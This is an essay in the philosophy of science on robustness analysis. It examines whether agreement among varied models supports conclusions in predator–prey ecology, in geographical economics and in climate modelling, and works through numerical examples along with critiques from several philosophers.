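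The first two steps are pure mathematics, so something else has to justify applying their results to real sharks and cod. Weisberg's answer was low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a mathematical structure can adequately represent a certain kind of thing in the world.

He explained the idea with the logistic equation for population growth. Suppose a biologist watches a population for 20 generations and finds that it grows logistically. She takes some risk if she predicts that this will continue, but much less if she claims only that the logistic model will keep predicting the population accurately *if* it keeps growing logistically. She can be nearly certain of this conditional, because biologists have used the equation successfully before and mathematicians have studied how it behaves.

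Weisberg thought robust theorems get their support in the same way. Ecologists have good reason to think that pairs of differential equations can represent how species affect each other. So when they prove that one feature of the equations leads to another, they can expect the corresponding feature of a real system to have the corresponding effect.

This is a reasonable defence of the implication claim, but it offers little support for the occurrence claim or the explanation claim. Weisberg acknowledged that to explain a real case, a theorist must also show that the core is present and that no other cause interferes.

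Ideally the theorist would check by observation, but Weisberg thought models could partly make up for missing data. He claimed that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the core, the real phenomenon is "very likely" to have a corresponding causal structure. Low-level confirmation doesn't support this claim. The core is in all the predator and prey models because ecologists put it there. If they had studied a lake where disease controlled the fish and predators hardly mattered, they could have written the same varied set of models, and all of them would have been wrong about the lake.

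### Woodward's kinds of robustness

In the same year, the philosopher James Woodward gave a general diagnosis of mistakes like this. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, argued that people use the word for several different things, and that they often take a good argument for one of them and apply it to another without checking that it still works. Woodward discussed four kinds:

- **Inferential robustness:** a conclusion drawn from data survives changes in the assumptions used to analyse the data.
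- **Derivational robustness:** a result follows from several sets of modelling assumptions.
- **Measurement robustness:** different ways of measuring something agree.
- **Causal robustness:** a relationship keeps holding when circumstances change, which is a sign that it is causal.

Measurement robustness, in which different ways of measuring the same thing agree, has the strongest argument behind it. When biologists count the fish in a bay with nets, sonar and divers, each method would have given a different number had there been fewer fish. This argument doesn't carry over to the models of predators and prey, because their results would be the same whatever happened in the bay.

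Derivational robustness is also easy to mistake for causal robustness. An ecologist could show that the Volterra principle is causally robust by spraying fields in wet and dry years and finding that the pests increase each time. Deriving the principle with and without a carrying capacity may suggest which fields to spray, but the ecologist would still have to spray them to show causal robustness.

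Woodward was sceptical about inferential robustness too. According to Houkes and Vaesen's *Robust!* (2012), he argued that robustness justifies belief in a conclusion only if every possible set of assumptions leads to it. Analysts can almost never check every set, and nobody has explained how a weaker standard would still justify belief. Robustness still has a more modest use, exposing hidden assumptions that otherwise different models share so that someone can test them.

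### The simulated wolves and sheep

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, claimed that the principle survives changes to a model's parameters, its structure and the way it represents animals. They also restated the principle's core in terms of "negatively coupled" species, where more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. In any such pair, other things equal, a general poison was supposed to increase the prey and reduce the predators.

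To change the representation, they replaced the equations with individual-based models, computer simulations that follow each animal separately. Space and time are discrete, chance affects each animal, and the modeller tests a poison's effect by running the program with and without it. The simulations remove an idealisation shared by all the differential equations, which let a population fall to a fraction of one animal and then recover. According to the documentation for the wolf and sheep model included with NetLogo, the simulation software they used, the classic equations underestimate extinctions when populations are small.

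Extinction was the main difficulty. Houkes and Vaesen report that in an early version of the simulation, one or both species died out at every setting. Weisberg and Reisman decided they needed a model in which both species survive, and they obtained the Volterra result after adding a carrying capacity for the prey.

Houkes and Vaesen object that the principle had become a design requirement. Failure to reproduce it would have cast doubt on the simulation, so success could hardly support the principle. This seems slightly unfair. Weisberg and Reisman rejected the early version because its animals died out, which left no lasting balance for a poison to shift. A simulation in which both species survived could still have shown the prey falling. But nobody can say how many further versions they would have tried in that case, so it is hard to tell how strongly the agreement supports the principle.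 The early version also shows that negative coupling is not enough to keep both species alive.

### Where the principle fails

Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, showed that Weisberg's three sets of equations agree because all three are special cases of one general model. In that model, the prey's growth per head is r × f(x), where x is the number of prey and f stays level or falls as x rises. Each predator's catch is p(x), which rises with x.

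The proof uses units in which the predator population is steady when p(x) equals the predators' death rate m. Poison raises m, and since p(x) rises with x, the number of prey has to rise. The ratio of predators to prey is r × f(x)/p(x). Poison lowers r, and the extra prey raise p(x) and either lower f(x) or leave it unchanged, so the ratio falls.

Räz's proof supports the implication claim better than any list of agreeing models. It covers infinitely many models and shows which assumptions produce the result, and it doesn't matter whether the models are independent. Räz recommends looking for a general proof whenever similar models yield the same result by similar derivations. His proof does not cover the simulated wolves and sheep, which belong to a different mathematical framework.

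It also establishes less than Weisberg's theorem claims, because the ratio of predators to prey can fall while the number of predators rises. In the model with satiation, if a predator can catch at most 4 prey per unit of time, K is 1,000, and the other figures are as before, the extra death rate of 0.2 moves the equilibrium from about 39 prey and 15 predators to about 83 prey and 17 predators. As Räz proved, the ratio falls, in this case from 0.38 to 0.20, but the number of predators goes up. Predators that are nearly full can't eat much more, so it takes more of them to hold a larger prey population steady.

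But that equilibrium is unstable, and the populations cycle around it. In the original Lotka–Volterra model, the average over a cycle equals the equilibrium, but Räz points out that Weisberg gave no argument that this is also true with satiation. Until someone supplies one, the change in the equilibrium doesn't show how the average number of animals changes, and the third of Weisberg's models provides less support than it seemed to.

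Räz also argues that the 2008 wording of the principle is false. Negative coupling concerns only how the two species affect each other, but the result also depends on how the prey grow on their own. The principle can fail if the prey's growth per head rises with their numbers, as it may when they are scarce, or if the catch drops as prey become more common, for example because they get in the predators' way or are toxic.

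These exceptions may be narrower than Räz suggests. He thinks some can occur at stable equilibria, but his own stability condition appears to rule this out for light doses of poison. In his type of model, an equilibrium is stable only if a slightly larger prey population would need fewer predators to hold it steady. A light dose makes the prey population slightly larger, so the number of predators must fall. The principle therefore looks safest for populations that settle at an equilibrium and receive little poison, and much less certain for populations that cycle or receive a lot.

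### Fish, ladybirds and DDT

Volterra developed his model to explain a pattern in fishery statistics. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the proportion of predators among the fish rose. When fishing returned to its earlier level after the war, the proportion fell. Fishing kills both predators and prey, so it should act like the poison. In the first model above, removing an extra death rate of 0.2 changes the populations from 35 prey and 8 predators to 25 prey and 10 predators, which raises the predators' share from about 19 per cent to about 29 per cent.

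The predicted direction is right, but this is weak evidence. Volterra already knew about the pattern when he built the model, so the statistics did not newly test it. Räz treats Volterra's account as a how-possibly explanation and notes that Pearson disputed the statistics on empirical and statistical grounds in 1927. Fishery statistics also depend on where crews fish and what they try to catch, and a war could easily change both.

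For pesticides, Weisberg and Reisman cite a history of the vedalia beetle. California imported this ladybird in the nineteenth century to control the cottony cushion scale, an insect that damages citrus trees. When growers sprayed DDT in the 1940s, they killed the beetles, and the scale insects came back.

This is better evidence than the fishery statistics, because people changed the death rate and the pest increased. But in the first model, a poison that kills only predators also raises the prey from 25 to 35, so we would expect the scale insects to return even if DDT had barely harmed them. The Volterra principle is more surprising, because it implies that a pest can benefit from a spray that kills it too. To test that, we would have to measure how many of each species the spray killed and follow both populations for long enough to see where they settled.

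Houkes and Vaesen, citing Weisberg and Reisman, describe the principle as empirically well documented in ecology. The Adriatic and citrus grove cases are consistent with the principle but don't justify so strong a description.

### Credible families of models

Houkes and Vaesen's main objection concerns the set of models a theorist chooses to compare. They imagine a physicist studying weights joined by springs and sliding on a frictionless plane. She varies the stiffness of the springs, finds the same motion each time, and then observes that motion in a real system. They argue that this gives her reason to believe in the structure her models share only to the extent that frictionless models were already credible. A robust theorem should therefore begin with a restriction such as "for all systems that this family of models represents".

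They go further and claim that the family gains no credibility even when someone observes a behaviour that all its members predict. That can't be right in general. If every frictionless model predicts a certain motion and rival families rarely do, observing the motion should make the frictionless family somewhat more probable. The support comes from the observation, but a physicist needs the derivations to know that the whole family predicts the motion.

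Their criticism of low-level confirmation is more damaging. They ask what exactly it is supposed to confirm:

- If it applies to differential equations in general, it is too broad to show that the Lotka–Volterra equations in particular suit sharks and cod.
- If it applies to the Lotka–Volterra family, robustness analysis assumes that the family is credible and can't make it more so.
- If it applies to each model separately, the models already had whatever support they needed before anyone compared them.

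The second reading fits Weisberg's example best. Houkes and Vaesen accept that, on this reading, robustness analysis can justify belief in the Volterra principle for systems that ecologists have independent reason to describe with Lotka–Volterra models.

They show how much the independent reason matters by applying similar equations in a field where that reason is weaker. Some researchers use a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species to model how new technologies replace old ones, as ballpoint pens replaced fountain pens. In 1995, Saviotti and Mani simulated many competing technologies and found that, when competition is intense, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. The result held for a range of growth rates and strengths of competition.

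Even if mobile phone models do disappear quickly, it would be premature to conclude that competition is the reason. A rival model explains the spread of technologies by dividing buyers into innovators and imitators, and others explain it by old products wearing out. Saviotti and Mani varied the numbers within models of competition, so their results could not show whether competition was the right mechanism to model. The inference from an increase in pests to the Lotka–Volterra mechanism has the same form, and it seems more convincing only because ecologists already know that ladybirds eat scale insects.

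Houkes and Vaesen also deny that the different kinds of robustness add up. A theorem that survives changes to both a model's numbers and its structure is not twice as robust as one that survives only changes to the numbers. Changing the numbers often reveals a range of values within which the result holds, rather than a common core. In the table above, for example, the prey end up more numerous than they started only if the extra death rate is below 0.75.

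Defenders of robustness can also compare agreement among models to variety of evidence. Scientists usually trust a hypothesis more when different kinds of evidence support it than when the same amount of evidence comes from one source. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012), James Justus denied that this principle justifies robustness analysis.

There is good reason to agree with him. If ecologists spray an orchard, a pond and a wheat field, the pests might decrease in any of them, so an increase in all three is varied evidence for the Volterra principle. Weisberg's three sets of equations are also varied, but they would have the same consequences even if pests had decreased in every field ever sprayed. Weisberg could accept this for the robust theorem, since he never claimed that comparing models confirms it. But if he accepts it, he has to give up his claim that a varied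 set of models makes the core "very likely" to exist in nature, because that claim treats the variety of the models as evidence about the animals.

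## Economic models from 2010: varying the assumptions known to be false

Economists can rarely test their theoretical models as directly as an ecologist can test the Volterra principle by spraying a field with pesticide. They also have no fundamental theory from which to work out how much harm a false assumption does. But they spend a great deal of time deriving familiar results from slightly different assumptions. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defended this practice as a way to find out which false assumptions the results depend on.

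"Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis" (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) notes that economists tend to ignore complaints about an unrealistic assumption until somebody builds a second model without that assumption and shows that the conclusion changes. Outsiders often find this annoying, but the second model is needed because an unrealistic assumption is not enough to discredit the first.

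### What the false assumptions are for

Kuorikoski and colleagues sort assumptions by their role in the model. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that the economist believes are at work, and together they form the core. Galilean assumptions are false, but their meaning is clear because each treats some other factor that probably matters as absent, for example by setting a cost to zero. The rest are tractability assumptions, and often nobody can say what a realistic version of one would look like.

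If a result disappears when an economist drops a Galilean assumption, she learns that another cause matters, whereas a result that disappears when she changes a tractability assumption was probably an artefact of the mathematics. Economists therefore most need to vary their tractability assumptions, and Cartwright complained in 2006 that they rarely do.

Economists can sometimes replace a false assumption with a more general one. Suppose a model assumes that Y rises with X in a straight line. If an economist can derive the same result assuming only that Y rises with X, the result does not depend on the straight line. Usually, though, economists can only replace one specific false assumption with another.

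### Why factories crowd into one region

The main example in the 2010 article comes from geographical economics, which tries to explain where economic activity takes place. In 1991 Paul Krugman published a model with two identical regions. Farmers are divided equally between them and can't move, whereas factory workers can. Each manufacturing firm makes its own variety of product, and its cost per unit falls as it makes more. Consumers like variety, and shipping manufactured goods between the regions is costly.

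Firms save on shipping by being near the larger market, and workers live more cheaply where most goods are made. Each new firm therefore makes a region more attractive to the next. But the farmers in the other region still want goods, and firms in a crowded region face tougher competition.

To see which side wins, suppose that all the factories are in the east and one firm considers moving west. In Krugman's model, the highest real wage it could pay there, as a multiple of the real wage in the east, is

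ω = T^(−μ) × [(1+μ)/2 × T^(1−σ) + (1−μ)/2 × T^(σ−1)]^(1/σ)

T is the number of crates that a firm has to ship for one to arrive. μ is the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods. σ measures how readily they switch between varieties, so a low σ means that firms have strong market power. (In this model it also goes with large economies of scale.)

The factor T^(−μ) reflects the higher cost of living in the west, where manufactured goods have to come from the east. The first term in the brackets represents the firm's sales to the east, which shipping costs reduce. The second represents its sales to western farmers, who pay a high price for goods from its eastern rivals.

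With invented values of μ = 0.3 and σ = 5, the results are:

| Crates shipped for each one that arrives | Real wage in the west relative to the east |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 2.0 | 1.15 |

When shipping is cheap, the firm can't pay enough to attract workers, so industry stays in the east. When shipping is expensive, the firm can profitably move. Stronger market power also favours concentration. With σ = 3, the figure in the middle row falls to 0.91. Kuorikoski and colleagues are interested in this pattern, in which industry concentrates when transport costs are low, market power is strong and economies of scale are high.

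### What the later models changed

Krugman's model relies on what economists in the field call "modelling tricks". One is the "iceberg" transport cost, under which a fixed fraction of every shipment melts in transit, so the model doesn't need to include a transport industry. Another is a formula for consumers' tastes that makes demand equally sensitive to price at every price.

In 2002, Gianmarco Ottaviano and his co-authors replaced both tricks with linear transport costs and a different formula for tastes, under which sensitivity to price varies and prices depend on where firms and consumers are. The main result still held. It also held in a series of models in which factories employ unskilled as well as skilled workers.

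Other results depended more on the models' assumptions. In Krugman's model, a small change in conditions can suddenly concentrate industry from both regions in one, and a temporary shock can have permanent effects. Economists generally regarded these features as distinctive of the approach. But Diego Puga showed in 1999 that the shift becomes gradual if the growing region gets congested or if firms differ from one another. In the 2002 model, the shift is still sudden, but temporary shocks no longer have permanent effects. These findings were a reason not to take all of Krugman's conclusions equally seriously.

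The main result failed in one case, when models dropped Krugman's assumption that farm goods cost nothing to ship. Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse reported in 2004 that industry stays dispersed when farm goods are expensive to ship. When farm goods are cheap to ship, industry concentrates at intermediate costs of shipping manufactured goods but disperses again when those costs become very low, because differences in food prices then push firms and workers apart.

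Kuorikoski and colleagues don't count this against the theorem. On their view, the free transport of farm goods was a Galilean assumption, so dropping it revealed another cause, and the theorem still holds where no such cost is significant. That is a fair reading here, since expensive food would plausibly discourage people from crowding together. But they admit that an economist can always interpret a failure either as a defect of the model or as the discovery of a new cause, and that the choice is fallible. A theorist who always chose the second would never have to give up a theorem, only keep adding exceptions to it. An exception for farm goods that are costly to ship may already exclude much of the world's economy.

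### Confidence without new data

Robert Sugden, known for treating models as descriptions of credible imaginary worlds, had objected that comparing models with each other doesn't justify conclusions about reality. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that economists learn only about models from such comparisons, but reply that economists don't trust all parts of a model equally. If they have more confidence in the core than in the tractability assumptions, learning that a result depends on the core gives them more reason to believe the result.

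Suppose an economist initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the core is enough to yield the result under any reasonable mathematical assumptions. If it isn't enough, she thinks that each set of tractability assumptions has a 0.2 chance of producing the result anyway. After one model yields the result, the probability that the core is enough is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

After a second model with different tractability assumptions yields it too, the probability is

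0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.96

If she also thinks there is a 0.6 probability both that the core is true of some real economy and that nothing there interferes, the probability that the result occurs there is at least 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.50 after the first model and 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.58 after the second. She has collected no data about that economy, but the second model helped her work out what follows from a belief she already held about it. If she had been certain that the core was false, both lower bounds would have been zero. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that robustness has no value if the substantial assumptions have no empirical merit.

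The figure 0.2² depends on the two sets of tractability assumptions being independent. If they contained the same error, the second model would necessarily agree with the first, and the probability would stay at 0.83. Models with a common core are not independent as wholes, so Kuorikoski and colleagues require independence only between the assumptions that the economist swaps. They define independence by what the modeller knows, because whether a result follows from a set of equations is not a matter of chance. She should have no positive reason to believe that if one tractability assumption leads to a particular error, the other does too. More formally, given that the result is correct, her prior probabilities of deriving it with each assumption should be roughly independent.

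This standard is too easy to meet, because modellers can meet it simply by not knowing that their models share a bias. The theorists who modelled group selection before 1978 apparently had no positive reason to suspect that their models were biased in the same direction. Kuorikoski and colleagues mention that case in a footnote and grant that independence is hard to establish in practice. An economist can therefore be justified, on their definition, in becoming more confident and still be badly wrong.

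### Idealisations that nobody replaces

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argued that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. Their first objection is that it always leaves some idealisations in place. The economist who replaces iceberg costs still assumes two regions, immobile farmers and much else that is false. While any false assumption remains, they argued, the theorist can't specify a causal mechanism, because the result may depend on that assumption. They held that the analysis confirms something only if it is "absolute", meaning that the modeller has dealt with every false assumption.

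One of their examples is the revenue equivalence theorem, according to which different kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue under certain conditions. Imagine two bidders whose valuations of a painting are independent and equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. If the winner pays the loser's bid, both should bid their true valuations, so the seller receives the lower valuation, which averages about £33. If the winner pays her own bid, both should bid half their valuations, so the seller receives half the higher valuation, which also averages about £33. The theorem holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it fails if the valuations aren't independent, as when each bidder would learn something about the painting's resale price from the other's bid.

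Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that this example supports their account. By changing assumptions, economists found that the theorem depends on one that is often false, so they know not to rely on the theorem. They gave a similar answer about a model of forest succession in which dead trees are replaced immediately. Its author had varied that assumption but not the others, and one test is not enough to make a theorem credible.

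They answered the general objection by arguing that no model gets rid of all its idealisations, so this standard would prevent any model from representing a mechanism. By the same reasoning, they said, a physicist who used a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would fail to represent gravity at all.

They are right that the standard is too strict, but the comparison with gravity is poor. The inaccurate constant in their comparison is off by about 0.3 per cent, and a physicist can calculate what difference that makes. In 2010 they had stressed that economics has no natural constants and that nobody may be able to measure how far an economic assumption is from the truth. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova had also anticipated an appeal to approximate truth, and answered that many of these assumptions are not even approximately true.

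Odenbaugh, in *Robustness Redux*, restated the problem as a dilemma. The assumption that replaces a worrying idealisation is either true or another idealisation. If it is true, the modeller could have used it from the start and had no need for robustness analysis. If it is another idealisation, the worry remains. This overlooks general assumptions. "Y rises with X somehow" may well be true even if nobody knows the true curve, and a modeller who derives the result from it no longer has to worry that the result depends on a straight line. *Idealizations and Partitions* gives a related defence of robustness analysis, arguing that it can confirm when the idealisations cover the space of possibilities in a specific way. Levins had asked for something similar in 1993. However, iceberg costs and linear costs are only two of the ways transport costs could rise with distance, so this defence doesn't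 yet cover the geographical models.

### Discovery or confirmation

If robustness analysis doesn't confirm an explanation, modellers need some other reason to do it. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova suggested that it helps them discover hypotheses. On their view, a model supplies a template of the form "in situations of some kind, feature F causes behaviour B", and varying the assumptions helps to identify F and B. The template becomes an explanation only when a scientist specifies the situation and tests the claim there. If ecologists poison a real predator-prey system and the prey increase, the result is a reason to believe the Volterra principle, and robustness analysis contributes nothing to that reason.

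The 2012 reply raises a good question about how filling in the details of a situation could turn these templates into causal knowledge if they have no causal content of their own. Economists choose models of people pursuing their own ends because they already think real people do so, and this belief gives the models some causal content from the start.

The two sides disagree less about confirmation than their titles suggest. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that robustness analysis is not empirical confirmation, and say that whether to use the word for a justified rise in confidence is "largely a terminological matter". They insist only that testing isn't the sole step that matters, since even before a test it is more sensible to spend money on a prediction derived from credible assumptions than on one that assumes cats are remotely controlled Martian robots.

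Robustness analysis can also affect what a test confirms. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that if two models fit some data equally well, a scientist has to compare them to know which shared parts the data may support. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova could accept this and still classify the comparison as discovery rather than confirmation.

### One toolbox and many economists

The second objection in *Buyer beware* is that modelling assumptions are rarely independent. Economists choose them from a standard set, and may choose the ones that yield the theorem they want. The shared framework may also make a theorem look robust when it would fail in a different framework.

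Kuorikoski and colleagues answered that only the false assumptions have to be independent. Iceberg and linear transport costs both rise with distance, but this shared assumption is realistic. Economists have to ask whether the false assumptions, that goods melt in transit and that costs rise in a straight line, distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues saw no reason to think they do.

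They also argued that although a single modeller may want her result to look robust, her rivals benefit from showing that it isn't. They said they did not know whether publication favours robust results, but would bet on the opposite. The geographical models give this argument only limited support. According to the list in the 2010 article, none of the papers that kept Krugman's main result under new assumptions was by Krugman, but Ottaviano was an author of all of them. The argument requires more diversity than this, although Ottaviano also co-wrote the paper in which the result failed.

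Kuorikoski and colleagues were most sympathetic to the worry about a shared framework, and said they agreed with it to some extent. They said that no amount of robustness analysis will help a field that never questions its core assumptions, but they did not believe this was true of economics. They thought a wider range of frameworks might be advisable, but warned that new frameworks bring new idealisations.

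### Assumptions that come in packages

The argument so far assumes that economists can replace one false assumption with another. In 2017, the philosopher Chiara Lisciandra questioned whether this is usually possible. Economists adopt a tractability assumption because the rest of the model depends on it, so replacing it may change the whole model's structure.

Iceberg costs show how this happens. If a firm charges p at the factory gate, a buyer in the other region pays Tp for each crate that arrives. A 1 per cent rise in p raises the delivered price by 1 per cent, so distant buyers react just as nearby buyers do, and the firm's best factory price is the same for both. If transport instead costs a flat amount t per crate, distant buyers pay p + t. The same rise in p then raises their delivered price by less than 1 per cent, and the sensitivity of their demand to p falls from σ to σp/(p + t).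 If σ = 5 and t = p, it falls to 2.5. The firm wants to charge distant buyers a different factory price, and the convenient mathematics of Krugman's model no longer works.

This may be why the 2002 model changed transport costs and tastes together. It still produced the result, so neither of Krugman's two tricks is indispensable. But the result might not survive if an economist changed only one of them, and each pair of assumptions might produce it for a different reason. If the result had failed, it would have been even harder to tell which change was responsible.

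*Model robustness in economics* (2022) replies that Lisciandra mistook the aim. Economists need to keep the component that a tractability assumption represents, such as costly transport, while varying the assumption's mathematical properties. This answers the charge that robustness analysis can't be applied to such models. But it gives up some of what the 2010 article promised, because an economist who has to change several assumptions at once learns less about each one.

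### Harris's objection and Lehtinen's concession

In 2021, Margherita Harris published a critique of the independence condition, subtitled "false analogies and equivocations". Kuorikoski and colleagues had taken their argument from measurement and experiment, where it resembles the case for believing independent witnesses. If two people who have never met describe the same robber, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the robber existed. Economic models share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

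Lehtinen sets out Harris's central argument in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*. An economist who has derived a result from the core and one set of tractability assumptions should think it more likely that she can derive it from the same core and another set. In the numerical example above, the probability that the second model will yield the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 before she has derived anything. After she derives the result from the first model, the probability rises to 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.2, or about 0.87, so the two derivations are not independent.

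The 2010 article also conflates two claims. In some places it says that agreement makes it more credible that the result *follows from* the core, which is the implication claim. In others it says that agreement "rationally increases our degree of belief in the result", which is the occurrence claim. An economist can get from the first to the second only if she has some confidence that the core is true. The independence condition has the same problem. It requires the derivations to be independent given that the result is correct, but whether real factories cluster has no effect on what follows from Krugman's equations. The economist needs to hold fixed whether the core is enough for the result. In the example, the models are independent once she knows that, which is all the calculation required.

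Lehtinen concedes that the condition fails and that agreement doesn't generally show a model's result to be true. But he points out that the failure supports the theorem. The first success makes the second more likely because it raises the probability that the core is responsible, which is what robustness analysis was meant to show.

He therefore no longer requires tractability assumptions to be independent of one another, and asks instead whether the result is independent of each of them. Before 2002, an economist might have suspected that Krugman's result depended on the iceberg assumption. She learned that it didn't when Ottaviano and his co-authors derived the result without that assumption. The more strongly she had suspected the assumption, the more she learned from the new model, and if she had never thought it could be responsible for the clustering of factories, she would have learned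 almost nothing.

High confidence requires much more, namely that every assumption in the family of models be either true or shown to be unnecessary. Lehtinen calls this condition Absolute Independence. Unlike the "absolute" analysis in *Buyer beware*, it doesn't require replacing each false assumption with a true one. He thinks most families of models fall short of it, but it would be absurd to demand it before allowing any increase in confidence, since no test except the last would then count.

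The distinction preserves a modest benefit of replacing assumptions, but Lehtinen's step from "unnecessary" to "not responsible" needs care. A theorist who replaced one of the biased assumptions in the group selection models would probably have got the same result from the remaining ones. This would have shown that the assumption was unnecessary, but not that the core was responsible. Replacing an assumption rules out only the possibility that the result depends on that assumption, so it gives little support to the core if many other assumptions could be responsible.

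Harris has since argued separately against treating agreement among models as explanatory reasoning, and Lehtinen has proposed rules for when such agreement confirms. Their exchange over the 2010 condition leaves the implication claim with some support, which grows as economists replace assumptions they had good reason to suspect. Support for the occurrence claim is limited by economists' confidence in the core, and the explanation claim needs evidence about particular places. A region's factories may have clustered there because of a coalfield or a port, even if Krugman's theorem is true. In a footnote to their 2012 reply, Kuorikoski and colleagues say they remain agnostic about whether the geographical economics result is valid.

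## Climate models from 2009: agreement among models that can be checked against observations

Climate modellers, like economists, rely on many assumptions that they know to be false. Unlike Krugman's models, theirs produce quantities, such as temperatures in degrees, that scientists can compare with measurements to find out how large each model's errors are and whether different models have the same errors. From 2009, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued that under these conditions agreement among models can help confirm an explanation. Her example was the claim that greenhouse gases caused much of the warming of the late twentieth century.

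### What goes into an ensemble

A global climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes, typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide, and calculates how air, water and energy move between them. The main equations come from well-tested physics. But clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers estimate their combined effect in each box using simplified rules called parameterisations. Modelling centres use different rules for clouds, ocean mixing and other small-scale processes.

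An ensemble is a group of models, or of runs of one model, compared on the same task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, relies heavily on ensembles from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The project's third round generally accepted results from any centre willing to take part, so nobody chose the models to cover the range of plausible assumptions. Some centres share large parts of their code, and some submit several versions of one model. Modellers also use many of the same observations to tune their models, which means adjusting uncertain parameters until the simulated climate is realistic. Two models may therefore agree with each other, and with past temperatures, partly because of how modellers built them.

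Climate scientists often drew confidence from agreement among models. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that did so, although the modellers had not evaluated how independent the models were.

### Lloyd's argument from shared physics

Lloyd makes her argument most fully in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2014). She starts from a comparison in the IPCC's 2007 report. In 58 runs of fourteen models that included greenhouse gases, the average warming over the twentieth century was about 0.8°C, close to the measured rise. Another 19 runs, from five models, included only natural causes such as volcanic eruptions. These runs also agreed with one another, but their temperatures were too low and did not follow the measured ones.

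The natural-only runs agreed on a false result, which is a good reason not to trust agreement by itself. They also provide a test that is often missing when modellers vary only their auxiliary assumptions. Without greenhouse gases, the simulations no longer matched observations, so the match depended on greenhouse gases in these models.

Lloyd also requires that the parts of each model have their own empirical support. The core of the greenhouse models is the physics of how certain gases absorb and emit heat, which John Tyndall investigated in laboratory experiments in the mid-nineteenth century. One model may combine this core with a cloud rule that fits measurements of moisture and droplet size, while another uses an incompatible rule that fits different measurements. The data are too incomplete to show which rule is better. Lloyd compares each model to an experiment that tests the core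 in different surroundings. If the models all reproduce the observed warming, she argues, scientists should have more confidence that the core is partly responsible for it.

Lloyd's use of observations strengthens the weakest part of Levins's 1993 reply to Orzack and Sober. His argument needed the modeller's list of variations to include the truth, which a list of convenient but false assumptions never does. Lloyd's variations aren't exactly true either, but observations suggest that they are adequate for some purposes. It is therefore less speculative to suppose that a result that holds under several reasonable treatments of clouds would also hold under the correct one.

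She also relies on the patterns of change that the models produce across the globe and at different heights in the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint, and finding one in the measurements is much stronger evidence against rival causes than a rise in the average temperature is.

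Most of the confirmation in this argument comes from the laboratory and the observations. The agreement among models adds a reason to think that the warming does not depend on one centre's treatment of clouds, which supports the implication claim. The observations then make this useful for explaining an actual event. Lloyd says that any variety at all among the models is confirmatory. That may be right for incremental confirmation, but two nearly identical models would add almost nothing. She also treats the models as randomly chosen members of their family, although she acknowledges that scientists assemble these collections for convenience. Because the family grew by copying successful code, it is not a random sample of the ways to model a climate.

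Her argument also requires someone to identify the shared core and show that it produces the result. Harris and Frigg (2022), in *Climate Models and Robustness Analysis*, set out three premises behind such reasoning, concerning the shared result, the models' common structure and the robust theorem that connects them. The theorem is hard to establish for a program in which thousands of calculations affect one another. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg claimed in 2010 that climate models are so complex that nobody can tell which part caused a particular error. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do trace errors to parts of models, by combining physical reasoning with what they know about how the components behave. His examples count against the claim that this is always impossible, but tracing one error to a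 cloud rule is easier than showing what produces the warming in every model of an ensemble.

### Parker on agreement about the future

Lloyd mainly wanted to explain warming that had already happened. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what follows when models agree about the future, where there are no observations yet. She considered whether such agreement shows that a hypothesis is likely to be true, whether it justifies much more confidence, and whether it makes a claim to have evidence more secure. For the climate models of the time, she called her findings on all three questions "disappointing".

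On the question of truth, suppose every model in an ensemble projects at least 2°C of warming by some date. If at least one model is probably right about that, then the warming will probably occur. This improves on the version in which the police must know that the thief took one of three roads, because a model only has to be right about whether warming will reach 2°C, not true as a whole.

A scientist can easily overestimate the probability that at least one model is right. On a yes-or-no question, at least one must be right whenever the models disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before running the models she assigns a probability of 0.9 to at least one being right and 0.5 to their disagreeing. The cases of disagreement account for 0.5 of the 0.9. The other 0.4 must come from cases in which all the models agree and are right, so once she learns that they agree, the probability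 falls to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. To justify even that figure, she needs an ensemble that either covers the serious uncertainties or has a good record on similar questions. An ensemble that any willing modelling centre can join is not guaranteed to cover those uncertainties.

Confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, as in the opening example of three models, and errors that the models share can bring that ratio close to 1. Shared errors also undermine security, because a scientist who doubts one model's treatment of clouds can fall back on a second model only if it does not have the same fault.

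Matching the past does not remove these problems. The climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl reported in 2007 that models which respond strongly to forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre, had tended to include less of it, so very different models could all reproduce twentieth-century warming. Suppose one model warms by 0.4°C for each watt of forcing and has a past forcing of 2 watts, while another warms by 0.8°C per watt and has a past forcing of 1 watt. Both produce 0.8°C of past warming. With 3 more watts of forcing, the first warms by another 1.2°C and the second by another 2.4°C.

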